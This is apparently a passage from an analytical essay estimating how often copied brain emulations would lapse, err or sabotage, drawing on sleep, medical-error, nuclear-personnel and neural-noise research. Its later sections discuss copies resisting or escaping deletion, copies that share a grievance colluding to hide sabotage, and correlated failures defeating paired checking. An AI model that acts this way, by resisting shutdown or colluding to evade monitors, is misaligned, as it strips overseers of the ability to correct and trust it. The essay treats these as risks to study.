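The simplest lapse to count is a slow reaction. *Sleep, Circadian Rhythms, and Psychomotor Vigilance* (Van Dongen and Dinges, 2005) describes a ten-minute test in which people respond as fast as they can to a repeated signal. A response that takes half a second or longer counts as a lapse of attention, which is much smaller than half an hour of careless work.

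In an experiment published in 2003, researchers randomly assigned 34 healthy young adults to four, six or eight hours in bed a night for two weeks and tested them every two hours during the day. Lapses stayed rare in the eight-hour group but increased day after day in the six-hour group, and even more in the four-hour group. By the end, the four-hour group was almost as impaired as people tested in the daytime during 88 hours without sleep. The volunteers mostly didn't notice the decline, and their sleepiness ratings rose at first and then changed little while their performance kept getting worse. A phone survey could therefore easily have missed it.

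The volunteers also did sums repeatedly, and the eight-hour group improved steadily with practice. The four-hour group hardly improved, but its scores didn't fall, so a boss who watched only that group might also have concluded that four hours in bed did no harm.

Other experiments suggest that lapses depend on both how much people sleep and how many days the restriction lasts. In *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (2003), 66 volunteers spent three, five, seven or nine hours in bed each night for a week, and lapses increased steadily in the three-hour group. *Predicting vigilance vulnerability during 1 and 2 weeks of sleep restriction* compared 5 hours a night with 6.5. Lapses increased equally fast in both groups in the first week. In the second week, the rate of increase rose to about 2.7 times the first week's in the 5-hour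 group but stayed about the same in the 6.5-hour group.

These are probably the easiest lapses for an employer of copies to prevent, since a copy that works for only one day never builds up two weeks of lost sleep.

### Mistakes on hospital wards

For *Impact of Extended-Duration Shifts on Medical Errors, Adverse Events, and Attentional Failures*, Barger, Ayas and colleagues (2006) surveyed 2,737 American interns, who are doctors in their first year after medical school, and collected 17,003 monthly reports in 2002 and 2003. Each month the interns reported whether they believed fatigue had caused them to make a significant medical error, and how many shifts of 24 hours or more they had worked. Those shifts lasted 32 hours on average.

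The last column below is a rough conversion to hours, which treats errors as independent of one another.

| Shifts of 24 hours or more that month | Average working week | Months with at least one error blamed on fatigue | About one such error every |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5 hours | 3.8% | 6,200 hours |
| 1 to 4 | 64.8 hours | 9.8% | 2,700 hours |
| 5 or more | 79.3 hours | 16% | 2,000 hours |

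Longer working weeks explain only part of the increase, since the rate per hour also tripled. Fatigue-related errors that harmed a patient were much rarer. Interns reported at least one in 0.2% of months with no long shifts and in 1.6% of months with five or more.

Even at the rate in the best row, a million copies working the same 55.5-hour weeks would make about 9,000 significant errors a week. That figure excludes errors the interns blamed on something other than fatigue.

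Barger and colleagues compared each intern's months with that same intern's other months, so the result can't come from careless interns having worked more long shifts. The odds of a fatigue-related error were 3.5 times as high in months with one to four long shifts as in months with none, and 7.5 times as high in months with five or more. The published margin of error for the first figure, 3.3 to 3.7, looks too narrow, because the months with no long shifts had only about 190 reported errors. A simple calculation gives a range of about 2.9 to 4.2 at the narrowest, which is still a large effect.

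A more serious problem is that interns had to name the cause themselves. Someone who has just worked 32 hours will more readily blame fatigue for a mistake that a rested colleague would put down to bad luck. But errors blamed on other causes became slightly more common in the months with long shifts, when they should have become rarer if interns were only changing what they blamed. Fewer than one in five invited interns volunteered, so the absolute rates may not hold for interns in general.

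In an earlier randomized trial, interns on a traditional schedule made 36% more serious errors than interns whose shifts stayed under 16 hours, which supports a causal effect, though a smaller one. Limiting doctors' hours in practice has had less consistent results. According to *Are Residents' Extended Shifts Associated With Adverse Events?*, a commentary on the survey, some earlier studies found fewer errors or complications after hours were cut, some found no change, and others found more.

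### Ordinary working days

People's performance on tests of mental ability varies from one occasion to another, even when they are trying to do well. *Within-Individual Variation in Cognitive Performance Is Not Noise* (Vaughan and Birney, 2023) reviews research in which people took equivalent tests on several occasions. Reaction times varied within a person about as much as they differed between people. For harder tasks such as reasoning, vocabulary and memory, the median within-person variation was 0.54 times the variation between people in one set of tests and 0.46 times in another. In a follow-up, the typical change between sessions was as large as the average difference between people almost nine years apart in age.

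The review also describes a 60-day study in which steadiness on one kind of task was mostly unrelated to steadiness on another. People with higher average scores varied more (the correlations were 0.34 for perceptual speed and 0.43 for working memory), so the most able job candidate might not be the steadiest.

Diligence at work seems to vary more than ability does. In *It depends how you look at it*, Beckmann, Wood and Minbashian signaled 115 managers at large Australian companies five times each working day for three weeks. Each time, the managers rated how hard-working, efficient, systematic and focused they were being at that moment. Variation within managers accounted for 74.6% of the variance in conscientiousness across the 4,378 replies. On the 0-to-6 scale, a manager's rating was typically about 1 point from his or her own average, while managers' averages typically differed from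 the group's by less than 0.6.

This agrees well with the rough estimate for the Italian office workers. The reliability of the changes within a manager was about 0.79, and after correcting for measurement error, each manager still varied over time about one and a half times as much as managers differed from one another. But the managers answered only half of the signals, so their worst hours may be missing from the data.

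*Integrating the Study of Within- and Between-Person Variability in Personality at Work*, a related chapter by Beckmann, Minbashian and Wood, reports that the importance, difficulty and urgency of the current task accounted for most of the variation within managers, far more than the 5% to 10% that the perceived situation seemed to explain in the studies of everyday life. Some of the difference may be an artifact, since a manager who is working hard on something has a reason to call it important. But managers may also save their effort for tasks that need it. If so, they spend many of their "careless" hours on routine email, and a million copies having such hours would do their employer little harm.

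In *Personality dynamics at work*, Beckmann, Birney and colleagues (2021) cite research that supports this distinction. Employees whose conscientiousness varied more overall tended to perform worse, but raising effort when a task demanded it was sometimes associated with better performance. In their own sample of 346 professionals, both kinds of variability were relatively stable over time and across settings.

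None of this gives a rate of lapses, because a rating of 2 for effort doesn't record a particular lapse. Safety analysts in nuclear power and aviation use a closer measure called the human error probability, which is the number of times people make a particular mistake divided by the number of opportunities to make it. They typically estimate it from operating records, simulator trials and expert judgment, then adjust it for conditions such as stress and time pressure.

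The number of lapses depends on the number of opportunities as much as on the probability of a lapse at each one. Suppose a trained worker skips 1 step in 1,000 and carries out 30 steps an hour. The worker would skip a step about every 33 hours, and a million copies would skip about 1.2 million steps in a 40-hour week. Most of these would do no harm if something later in the process caught them. A human error probability describes a typical trained worker under stated conditions, so an employer can't use it to determine whether a particular worker skips 1 step in 300 or 1 in 3,000. These probabilities also generally exclude deliberate acts.

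### Removals from nuclear posts

The US military's Personnel Reliability Program, which certifies people to work with nuclear weapons, offers evidence of how often carefully selected people turn out to be unreliable. Candidates go through a background investigation, a security clearance, a medical evaluation, a review of their files and an interview. Commanders can later withdraw the certification, and *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991) gives the official counts of withdrawals for 1975 to 1990.

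The program removed 5,128 of 119,625 people (4.3%) in 1975 and 1,900 of 66,510 (2.9%) in 1990. The counts for all sixteen years add up to 66,133 removals in about 1.65 million person-years, or 4.0% a year.

| Reason for removal | Number, 1975–1990 | Average yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 19,863 | 1 in 83 |
| Mental, physical or character traits | 13,413 | 1 in 123 |
| Court martial, serious conviction or contempt for authority | 10,660 | 1 in 154 |
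| Poor attitude or motivation (1978–1989 only) | 10,132 | 1 in 121 |
| Alcohol abuse | 6,919 | 1 in 238 |
| Negligence in duty | 5,146 | 1 in 320 |

Negligence is the closest match to a lapse, and contempt for authority is the closest to defiance, but neither is a good match. The row that includes contempt for orders also includes convictions for things done on a weekend, and no row counts refusals or sabotage.

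The figures also count commanders' decisions, so they depend on what commanders look for and hear about. Abrams attributes most of the decline in the removal rate to the drug tests and "zero tolerance" policy that the military introduced in 1981. Removals for drug abuse fell, while those for alcohol abuse rose.

Some people should have lost their certification earlier. In about a year starting in January 1989, four men connected with one submarine base in Washington State killed themselves or others. The base had 1,024 certified personnel. A young Marine guard shot himself. A submarine technician suffocated an elderly couple, an officer who had commanded a submarine group stabbed two people to death, and another technician shot three people dead and then himself. All four had held certification, and recent reviews had found no reason to withdraw it. The Marine had behaved strangely for weeks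 and talked about suicide. The second technician drank heavily, carried an unregistered gun and claimed to be a trained assassin, but nobody had told his superiors.

The four cases show that a clean review can miss serious trouble, even when colleagues have seen signs of it. But dividing four by 1,024 would not give a valid rate, because the base attracted attention for having so many cases. The cases also weren't acts against the military's nuclear work.

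Abrams goes too far in the other direction when he concludes from the 1990 figures that at least 1,900 unstable people were in the nuclear forces at any one time. That is the number removed over the whole year. If each had been unfit for six months before removal, about 950 would have been in their posts at any one time, plus any who were never caught.

His series ends in 1990, and later figures would not be directly comparable. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), a report by the US government's audit office, counts 10,603 people certified under the program at the end of 2016, and another 36,464 Air Force security staff under separate standards. These are counts of people in certified posts, so they don't give a removal rate. The grounds for suspension or removal now include medical issues, debts and unexplained wealth. GAO also describes reviews from 2014 that found intrusive inspections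 had left units more focused on passing them than on making sure their people were reliable.

Daily diaries can pick up acts of defiance that never reach a commander, but they are a poor measure of serious ones. Psychologists study "counterproductive work behavior", which covers everything from long breaks and rudeness to theft and sabotage. A daily score that averages all of these mostly reflects the mild and common ones. People planning sabotage also have an obvious reason not to report it in a survey. A usable rate of refusal would need the number of refusals, the number of orders given and some record of what the orders were, since refusing to falsify a safety report is very different from refusing to file one.

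### One rate, very different workforces

Even a perfect count of sabotage would give only the rate for a group, and a pattern in a group need not hold for any one person in it. Among the Australian managers, those who were more tense and frustrated than their colleagues tended to be less diligent, with a correlation of −0.26 between the two averages. But a typical manager worked slightly harder than usual when more tense than usual, with a correlation of 0.11. An employer who applied the pattern across managers to a template's copies might try to make them more diligent by calming them down, and get slightly less work from them as a result.

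The problem is much bigger with rare acts, as the earlier example of 1 potential saboteur in 100 employees showed. Suppose 1 worker in 1,000 commits sabotage in a given year. Everyone might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing it, or one person in 1,000 might be nearly certain to do it while the rest never would. A company with many different employees would see about the same number of acts in both cases. A company staffed with copies of one randomly chosen worker would not, because in the second case it would most likely see no sabotage but would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeing it from nearly every copy.

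In the table, a copy-year is one copy working for one year.

| How the risk is spread | Acts in a million copy-years of one random template | Chance that someone who did it one year does it again the next |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a risk of 1 in 1,000 | about 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 person in 100 has a risk of 1 in 10 | none (99% chance) or about 100,000 (1%) | 1 in 10 |
| 1 person in 1,000 is nearly certain to do it | none (99.9% chance) or nearly a million (0.1%) | nearly certain |

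The expected number of acts is about 1,000 in all rows, but the employer can plan for sabotage as a routine loss only in the first row.

For the same reason, the share of one certified person's copies that would need removing each year could differ from the nuclear program's 4%. For most templates it could be close to zero.

### Which row is true?

Repeat offenses are the most direct evidence. If p is each person's yearly risk, and it stays the same from year to year, the chance that someone who has done it once will do it again the next year is

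average of p² ÷ average of p

When everyone has the same risk, this equals the ordinary rate, and it rises as the risks become more unequal. Among a million workers followed for two years, about 1 would commit sabotage in both years under the first row's assumptions, about 100 under the second's, and nearly 1,000 under the third's.

Employers tend to fire saboteurs, and the nuclear program removes people from their posts, so the second year of data is usually missing for the people who lapsed. Comparing removals by length of service could help. Suppose 1,000 recruits join a program that removes 4% of them in the first year. If they all have the same yearly risk, about 40 are removed in the first year, 38 in the second and 37 in the third. If the 4% were unsuitable people whom the screening missed, 40 are removed in the first year and hardly anyone after that. The nuclear program's yearly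 totals mix new recruits with veterans, so they can't be used to tell these patterns apart. Counts by year of service could be, although a falling rate might also mean that people settle down with experience.

Researchers could also compare known saboteurs with colleagues who had the same job, access and boss. If the two groups had looked alike for years beforehand, that would suggest that the risk is shared across people or that people change suddenly. Long histories of similar trouble among the saboteurs would suggest instead that the risk is concentrated in a few people. This method can find only differences that somebody recorded at the time, and it works only if the saboteurs who were caught resemble those who weren't.

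Lesser offenses are easier to study because people usually keep their jobs after committing them. By the percentages above, the interns reported a fatigue-related error in about 11% of months. About 75% of interns would report at least one error in a year if each had the same 11% chance every month, but only 11% would if the same interns made an error every month.

The comparison of each intern's own months is strong evidence against the second pattern. Interns who reported an error every month, or never reported one, add nothing to that comparison, so it was possible only because many interns reported errors in some months and not in others. The risk of fatigue-related errors therefore seems to be spread fairly widely among interns and to depend heavily on the schedule.

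Some people lapse more than others. In *Interindividual differences in attentional vulnerability moderate cognitive performance during sleep restriction*, the more vulnerable of 15 young men had significant changes in lapses during the experiment, and the less vulnerable did not. That result is partly circular, because the researchers measured vulnerability by how much a man's lapses had increased. Stronger evidence comes from a study in which 21 adults each went without sleep for 36 hours on three occasions. The same people tended to do badly each time, and how much they had slept in the week before explained only part of this pattern. An employer should therefore expect every template to produce some lapses, and some to produce many more than others.

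There is no comparable evidence for sabotage. The removals from nuclear posts are weak evidence that it is concentrated in particular people, since half were for drug abuse or character traits, which are often lasting features of a person. But these are reasons to distrust someone, and most of the people removed presumably never sabotaged anything.

Even good data on repeat offenses would miss one possibility. Perhaps nobody is a lasting saboteur, but each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of going through a crisis in which sabotage becomes nearly certain. Few people would then offend in two different years, so the records would look just like the first row of the table, but copies would behave quite differently. If the employer scanned the template during an ordinary week and the copies never met a crisis of their own, there might be no sabotage at all. If the scan took place during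 the crisis, nearly every copy might start work already intending sabotage. The Marine's strange behavior had lasted several weeks, so a scan made in that period would have captured a very different man than a scan made a year earlier.

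## Would copies started from one saved state show the person's whole range?

To learn how Ana behaves, an employer could follow her for 80,000 working hours, about a whole career, or start 80,000 copies of her at once and watch each for an hour. But if all the copies start from a state saved at nine o'clock on a good Tuesday, the employer would see 80,000 versions of the same Tuesday morning, and might see nothing of how she behaves in a week when she has flu or a month when she hates her boss.

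The earlier estimates assumed that the copies' hours would resemble a random selection from her life.

### One person for years or many at once

A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same distribution as observing many cases at one moment. *Studying Behaviour Change Mechanisms under Complexity* explains this using a spreadsheet with a row for each of 100 people and a column for each of 100 occasions. If the process is ergodic, the average along any row equals the average down any column. Smoking is not ergodic. If it were, everybody in a country where 20% of people smoke would smoke for 20% of their life.

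Ergodicity is a concept from thermodynamics that the psychologist Peter Molenaar brought into his field. *Ergodicity in psychology* (Hamaker and Schuurman, 2025) gives two conditions that a psychological process must meet to be ergodic. It must be stationary, which means that a person's average, variability and other statistical properties stay the same over time. It must also be homogeneous, meaning that these properties are the same for everybody. A person's frustration while learning calculus probably isn't stationary, because it fades with practice. The Australian managers described earlier didn't meet the second condition, because tenser managers tended to be less diligent, whereas a typical manager was slightly more diligent when tenser.

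Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus found similar failures in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, which compared groups with individuals in six samples of about 90 people, each of whom gave about 90 reports. The averages agreed fairly well, but the variance around them was two to four times larger within individuals than within groups. *Person, Population, Mechanism* highlights their results on fear and avoidance. Across people, the two always went together, but for some individuals they were unrelated over time, and a few were more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid.

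Mistry, Branigan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control*, found that some links between brain activity and performance ran in one direction across children and in the opposite direction within a child. They used an existing study's brain scans of more than 4,000 children and adolescents, who had to press a button when they saw an arrow but hold back if a stop signal followed. A more familiar example from the paper is that fast people are often more accurate than slow people, but anyone who hurries makes more mistakes.

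Researchers disagree about how far to take this. *Statistics is not measurement* (2025) takes the strongest position, that differences between people are uninformative about variation within a person. Adolf and Fried took a more moderate view in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, their response to Fisher and colleagues. They argued that processes can be more or less ergodic, and that conclusions about groups can apply to individuals once researchers account for how people differ and how they change. This view seems more reasonable, and it is encouraging for anyone studying copies, because most of the failures above arise from differences between people, and copies of Ana start out with no such differences.

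Stationarity is more doubtful. Hamaker and Schuurman say that most, if not all, psychological processes change over a lifetime, though some may be roughly stable for a time. If Ana turns against her employer at 45, short-lived copies of her at 30 won't show it, however many are run.

Even if Ana were perfectly ergodic, that would not solve the employer's problem, because ergodicity concerns the long run. One second after copying, a million copies of her still have the same mood, tiredness and plans, and they need time to become different from one another.

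### How long the copies stay alike

How much time they need depends on the condition. Suppose a mood loses half its effect every three hours, the rate assumed earlier for the slow causes among Italian office workers, while new events keep pushing each copy's mood up or down. After t hours, the share of the starting mood that remains is 0.5^(t/3). The variance in mood among the copies, as a share of the variance in Ana's own moods over many weeks, is

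1 − 0.25^(t/3)

| Hours since copying | Starting mood that remains | Variance among copies, as a share of Ana's own |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 79% | 37% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% |
| 8 | 16% | 98% |

On these assumptions, copies that run for a full working day would between them end it in almost every mood Ana normally has, however cheerful she was when she saved the state. An hour would be too short for the copies to reach that range of moods.

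Conditions that change more slowly are different. Suppose Ana has a personal crisis about once in 20 years. It lasts a month on average and has the same chance of ending each day. If a million copies were at random points in her life, about 4,100 of them would be in a crisis at any time. The table shows the average number of copies in a crisis when they all start from one saved state.

| Saved state | How long each copy runs | Copies in a crisis, on average |
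|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | One day | 70 |
| Ordinary week | One month | 1,500 |
| Ordinary week | One year | 3,800 |
| During a crisis | One day | nearly all |

So with day-long copies from an ordinary week, multiplying Ana's rate by the number of copy-hours gives an answer about 60 times too high. The error would be even larger if only a bereavement or a divorce could start a crisis and the copies had no contact with anyone outside the office. In that case, the number in the first row should be close to zero.

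The saved state's contents also depend on how the employer obtained it. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, expect the first scan of a biological brain to capture its structure but not its activity. The scan might miss working memory and some chemical concentrations, and the emulation would probably wake with amnesia for the period just before it. A passing bad mood might also be lost. A grudge that Ana has held for months would survive, since it is presumably stored in the connections between her neurons. A state saved from an emulation that is already running would preserve everything in it, including a passing mood.

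### What makes one copy differ from another

The most obvious source of difference between the copies is their input. One copy gets a pile of neat invoices, and another gets a rude email. The differences then grow, because the copy that answers the email sharply gets a sharper reply. The situation at any one moment seems to explain only a small part of how a person's behavior varies, but the effects of many situations can add up over a day.

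If copies start from the same state and receive identical inputs, they can differ only if something in the emulation is random. Ordinary software is deterministic, so a million such copies would run in the lockstep described earlier. They would show no behavior that the first copy didn't and do no additional useful work, so an employer would have little reason to run them.

Real brains contain a good deal of noise; a signal arriving at a synapse, for instance, often fails to release any of the chemical that would pass it on. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest imitating this noise with a pseudorandom number generator, which turns a starting number, called a seed, into a long sequence that looks random. An employer could then keep copies identical by giving them the same seed and the same inputs, or let them diverge by giving them different seeds. Sandberg and Bostrom expect the diverging copies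 to stay within the range of what the original person might have done with the same noise.

Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, ran this experiment on a small scale. They simulated a piece of rat cortex with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses, saved its state, and resumed it twice with different random seeds. Within 20 milliseconds, the difference between the two runs' neuron voltages had reached more than half its eventual size. After about 400 milliseconds, the researchers could no longer detect that the runs had started from the same state.

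They then fixed the random numbers, which would have made the two runs identical, and added one extra electrical pulse, or spike, in one neuron. The runs still diverged, though more slowly. Even a tiny current that shifted most spikes by less than a twentieth of a millisecond eventually made them diverge. The network is chaotic, which means that it amplifies very small differences. If an emulated human brain behaves the same way, copies would be unlikely to stay identical by accident. Reading two emails that differed by one character would be enough to separate them. Rounding errors might also separate them, if two computers added the same numbers in a different order.

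But neurons can diverge without the person behaving differently. When Nolte and colleagues fed both runs the same signals, recorded from a rat whose whiskers were being moved, the overall pattern of activity looked almost identical, even though the voltages of individual neurons diverged about as fast as before. A strong shared input can apparently keep the larger pattern the same while the details vary. The simulated tissue had no body and made no decisions, so this is only a hint about people, but it fits everyday experience. Ana would probably answer "yes" in every run if someone asked whether she wanted her salary, and noise would matter mainly when she was close to undecided.

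Some of what looks like noise in a living brain may be unrecorded input. *Neural variability, or lack thereof* notes that single neurons respond very reliably when researchers inject a current directly, and argues that noise from separate synapses mostly averages out. *Identification of interacting neural populations* gives the example of vision experiments in which an animal's eyes may point in a slightly different direction on each trial. An employer could hold such inputs constant across emulations, making the emulations more alike than repeated observations of a living person suggest. In Nolte and colleagues' simulation, however, synaptic noise had a large effect once the network amplified it.

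In *Misbehaving Machines* (2011), the philosopher Corry Shores argues that noise could have much larger effects. He notes that irregularities in the brain resemble "pink noise", in which slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones. He connects this with the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot's idea of "wild" randomness, in which extreme events are far more common than a bell curve implies and one odd event can have effects long afterward. A person and a perfect copy might therefore "veer off wildly" from each other.

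If Shores is right, an employer should expect a few very strange copies even from a calm saved state. But his argument confuses how fluctuations are related over time, which pink noise describes, with how extreme they get. Pink noise can occur with fluctuations that follow a bell curve and contain no unusual extremes. Lasting effects are plausible, since a chance thought can change what someone does for the rest of the day. But nobody has shown that neural noise alone can turn a contented person into a saboteur the same day.

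### Starting fresh every hour

If copies resemble their saved state for the first hour or so, an employer could choose a good state and never let the copies get far from it. Shulman (2010) proposed this in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. The employer would regularly save an emulation's state and find the moment when it was most productive. For each short task, the employer would start a copy from that moment, delete it when the task was done, and give the computing power to a fresh copy.

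Saving the states should be affordable, since Hanson estimates that emulations could keep an archive copy at least every five minutes of experienced time. Shulman thinks the method could multiply productivity severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. That sounds optimistic, but much of the gain would come from eliminating time off. A person who works 40 hours a week is away for the other 128, while a copy that always starts fresh needs no nights or weekends. Hanson puts the saving from short-lived copies at a factor of two or three, compared with emulations that already work about 12 hours a day.

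Shulman also wants the copies deleted so that their values don't drift. A copy that works for years might come to resent its employer or change its politics, but one that exists for an hour hardly has time to. He imagines an army or police force staffed by copies of one trusted state, with each copy replaced after working briefly.

Short-lived copies started from one saved state would be only slightly steadier than Ana herself. Her conscientiousness averages 5.1 out of 7, with a standard deviation of 0.9. Suppose slow conditions such as mood and fatigue account for 25% of her variance, the most that the earlier division allows. A saved state fixes that part and leaves the other 75%, so the standard deviation among the copies would be 0.9 × √0.75, or about 0.78, which is 13% lower than Ana's own.

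Choosing a good state helps more than fixing an ordinary one. Ana's best hour in a 40-hour week would typically rate about 7. If an employer saved the state behind that hour, the copies would average only about 5.6, because most of what made the hour good (an easy task, a friendly client, luck) would not be in the saved state. The employer could do better by running the state from each of the 40 hours many times and keeping the one with the highest average, which would be about 6.1.

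| Whose hours | Average | Standard deviation | Share rated 3 or lower | Such hours in a week of a million copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's ordinary life | 5.1 | 0.90 | 1.0% | 390,000 |
| Copies of an ordinary state | 5.1 | 0.78 | 0.35% | 140,000 |
| Copies of the best of 40 states | 6.1 | 0.78 | 0.004% | 1,600 |

On these figures, Shulman's method would remove more than 99% of the very careless hours, even though the copies would vary almost as much as Ana does. The last row depends heavily on the assumption of a bell curve, because a rating of 3 is now nearly four standard deviations below average. With the heavier-tailed Student t curve used earlier, the figure would be about 75,000 hours instead of 1,600, which would still be a large improvement on the original.

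### What a fresh start leaves in place

Starting each copy fresh removes causes of variation that build up during work, such as tiredness, boredom and grudges. If a client insults one copy, that copy will be gone within the hour, and the next one will meet the client in a good mood.

If something about the task is insulting or provoking, it will provoke each new copy, and none of them will have learned to shrug it off. Ana might refuse an instruction she considers wrong even at her most rested and productive, and if so, the copies would refuse it too. They also inherit whatever else was in the saved state, including any mistaken beliefs. Shulman chooses the state for its productivity, which doesn't rule out anger, because people can be very productive while they are furious with someone.

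If 1 copy in 100,000 refuses to work when it learns that it is a copy, an employer who starts a million copies and keeps them running should expect ten such refusals in total. If the employer instead replaces every copy each hour, that means starting 40 million copies in a 40-hour week, and the employer should expect 400 refusals every week. The employer can prevent this by saving the state after Ana has heard the news and got used to it, so that no later copy hears it for the first time.

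Being deleted may be harder to get used to. Shulman's proposal depends on copies that are willing to sacrifice themselves for a group of related copies, which he calls a superorganism. He says that emulations concerned with their own survival "would prefer to escape". Some people might accept deletion because they think what matters is that someone with their memories and character survives. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of the philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that the person dies.

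So if Ana said that deletion would not bother her, she would be in respectable company. But the survey asked about a person who continues as a copy, while a worker at the end of its hour has no later version of itself, only siblings who never lived that hour. The method therefore removes several of the slow causes of bad behavior and adds a motive for defiance that Ana never had. (Shulman would test the copies' loyalty beforehand.)

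### Jobs that take longer than an hour

Many jobs take longer than an hour to understand. Suppose a copy works well for six hours before it tires. If it needs one hour to read its predecessor's notes, it loses a sixth of its time, and if it needs three, it loses half. A job that takes more than six hours to understand can't be done this way.

Shulman proposes taking a new snapshot after the emulation has learned what it needs, and starting all the copies for the short subtasks from there. The employer then pays for the learning only once. This works well for three hours of reading, and a good night's sleep before the snapshot would remove the tiredness. But some jobs need 200 hours of preparation, or five working weeks. In that time, Ana could learn the client's accounts and also come to dislike the client, and every copy would start with both the knowledge and the dislike.

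Hanson argues in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply to Shulman on his blog Overcoming Bias, that a system which allows only brief copies of one central emulation could innovate much less. Copies that do different work adapt to it in different ways, and there may be no easy way to merge them into one mind with all their adaptations. An emulation that is best on average across many tasks may be much worse at each one than a specialist.

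Suppose 1,000 copies of Ana each spend a year with a different client. The employer can save any one of them, and that copy will know one client very well. It can also ask all 1,000 to write notes, but notes convey facts much better than they convey a feel for when a client is hiding something. If the employer deletes the copies every hour, none of them acquires that feel.

Shulman's paper allows for some learning. He suggests training thousands or millions of copies in different ways, testing them, and using the best to make the next generation. This could produce excellent specialists, but it discards what the other copies learned, so Hanson's objection about merging still stands.

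They disagree less about short-lived copies than it seems. Hanson's own scenario relies mostly on short-lived spurs, even though these give up the chance to learn from their work. He mainly objects to using them for everything. The workforce would probably be mixed, with brief copies doing routine tasks and long-running ones doing jobs that reward experience. The long-running copies would have time to reach much more of Ana's range, including its bad end, and would tend to hold the more responsible jobs.

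Hanson also doubts that an employer needs such tightly shared values. Copies could agree to the terms of their lives before anyone creates them, much as workers sign contracts, and ordinary property rights could handle most conflicts. That may be enough for copies that want a good reputation or a future, but a contract does less to restrain a copy with an hour to live.

### When failures come together

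A shared saved state affects how failures cluster as well as how many there are. As before, the expected number of failures is N × p, where N is now the number of copies and p is each copy's chance of failing on a given day. The variance also depends on r, the correlation between any two copies' failures:

variance = N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × r]

The part before the square brackets is the variance for independent copies, and the part inside them accounts for pairs of copies that tend to fail on the same day. Each copy belongs to N − 1 pairs, so in a large workforce even a small r has a large effect.

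With a million copies and a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, every row of this table has an expected 100 failures a day.

| Correlation r | Standard deviation of daily failures |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 |

When r is 0, nearly every day has between 70 and 130 failures, so the employer can plan for a small repair team. With a standard deviation of 1,000 around an average of 100, most days must have few failures and a few days must have very many, because the number can't go below zero. For example, there might be no failures on 99 days out of 100, and about 10,000 on the remaining day, when a piece of news gives every copy a 1% chance of failing.

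A correlation of 0.01, which psychologists would treat as zero for most purposes, is large for rare events. If one copy has failed, the chance that a particular other copy fails on the same day is p + r × (1 − p), which is about 1%, or about 100 times the usual 0.01%.

The employer could easily miss this. In the example with one bad day in 100, there is a 37% chance that the first 100 days include no bad day. The employer would then have a record of 100 million copy-days of perfect work and might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the copies never fail.

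Nobody has measured r for copied minds. It should be higher when copies share a saved state, do the same task and hear the same news at the same time, and lower when their inputs differ. The rat cortex simulation is consistent with this. Different seeds made its two runs diverge, but a strong shared input kept their overall activity similar.

### Can copies catch one another's failures?

Scattered failures are fairly easy to contain. If one copy approves a false invoice or starts deleting files, a normally behaving copy nearby can raise the alarm. Suppose the employer arranges the million copies in 500,000 pairs, with one member checking the other's work, so that harm occurs only if both fail on the same day. If failures are independent, the chance that a given pair fails on a given day is p², or 1 in 100 million, and the employer should expect one double failure every 200 days.

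With r at 0.01, the expected number is about one every two days, 100 times as many. In the example above, they would all come on the bad days, about 50 at a time. If r is 1, the checker fails whenever the worker does, so checking achieves nothing. A checker that shares the worker's mistaken belief will approve the mistake, and one that shares the worker's grievance may help hide the sabotage.

The main concern is whether the failures include the copies that were supposed to notice them, not the number of failures alone, since even 10,000 in a day leave 99% of the copies working. Deliberate defiance carries a further danger, because copies that turn against the employer on the same day, for the same reason, can guess one another's thoughts and could act together without much planning. Honest mistakes are easier to spot and correct when 10,000 copies make the same one than when they make different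 ones.

Shulman's method could therefore lower the average number of failures but make the worst days worse. If relying on one excellent state cuts p from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 but raises r from 0.0001 to 0.01, the average falls from 100 failures a day to 10, while the standard deviation rises from 100 to about 316.

An employer could reduce this risk by using many saved states instead of one. If the million copies came from 100 different states, and only copies from the same state tended to fail together, an r of 0.01 within each group would give a standard deviation of about 100 instead of 1,000. The employer would have to accept states slightly worse than Ana's best. All 100 would still be Ana, with the same convictions, so an order that offended her deeply could provoke every group at once. For the most important checks, it would be safer to use copies of somebody else.

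## Can choosing and testing the mind remove the rare states?

An employer who could copy anybody could choose someone whose behavior varies less than Ana's, then test copies of that person far more thoroughly than any company tests a recruit today. Both steps should reduce the number of careless hours, but they would do less to prevent rare, deliberate harm, because the tests might never include whatever would provoke it.

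### Choosing someone steady

A narrow spread can be just as valuable as a high average, which is what employers usually look for. If Ana's states follow a bell curve with an average of 5.1 and a standard deviation of 0.9, a million copies living as she does would have about 390,000 hours a week rated 3 or lower. With the same average and a standard deviation of 0.7, they would have about 54,000. Someone with Ana's spread would need an average of 5.7 to do as well.

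People differ in lasting ways in how much their behavior varies, but a short measurement is a poor guide to those differences. Beckmann and colleagues surveyed managers during up to five three-day training courses over two years, and corrected each manager's standard deviation for the limits of the scale. For conscientiousness, the corrected standard deviations from any two courses had an average correlation of 0.26. Each manager gave about 19 reports across all the courses, so each standard deviation was based on only a handful of them. Longer measurement should be more reliable.

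Because the measure is so noisy, the steadiest of many candidates is partly lucky. Suppose an employer measures 1,000 people once and picks the one with the narrowest spread. If the results follow a bell curve, that person will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations steadier than average. On a second measurement, their expected advantage is only 0.26 × 3.2, or about 0.8 standard deviations, because most of the original margin came from a few unusually even days. Measuring 100 people four times each and averaging the results would find someone about 1.0 standard deviations steadier than average, with fewer than half as many measurements.

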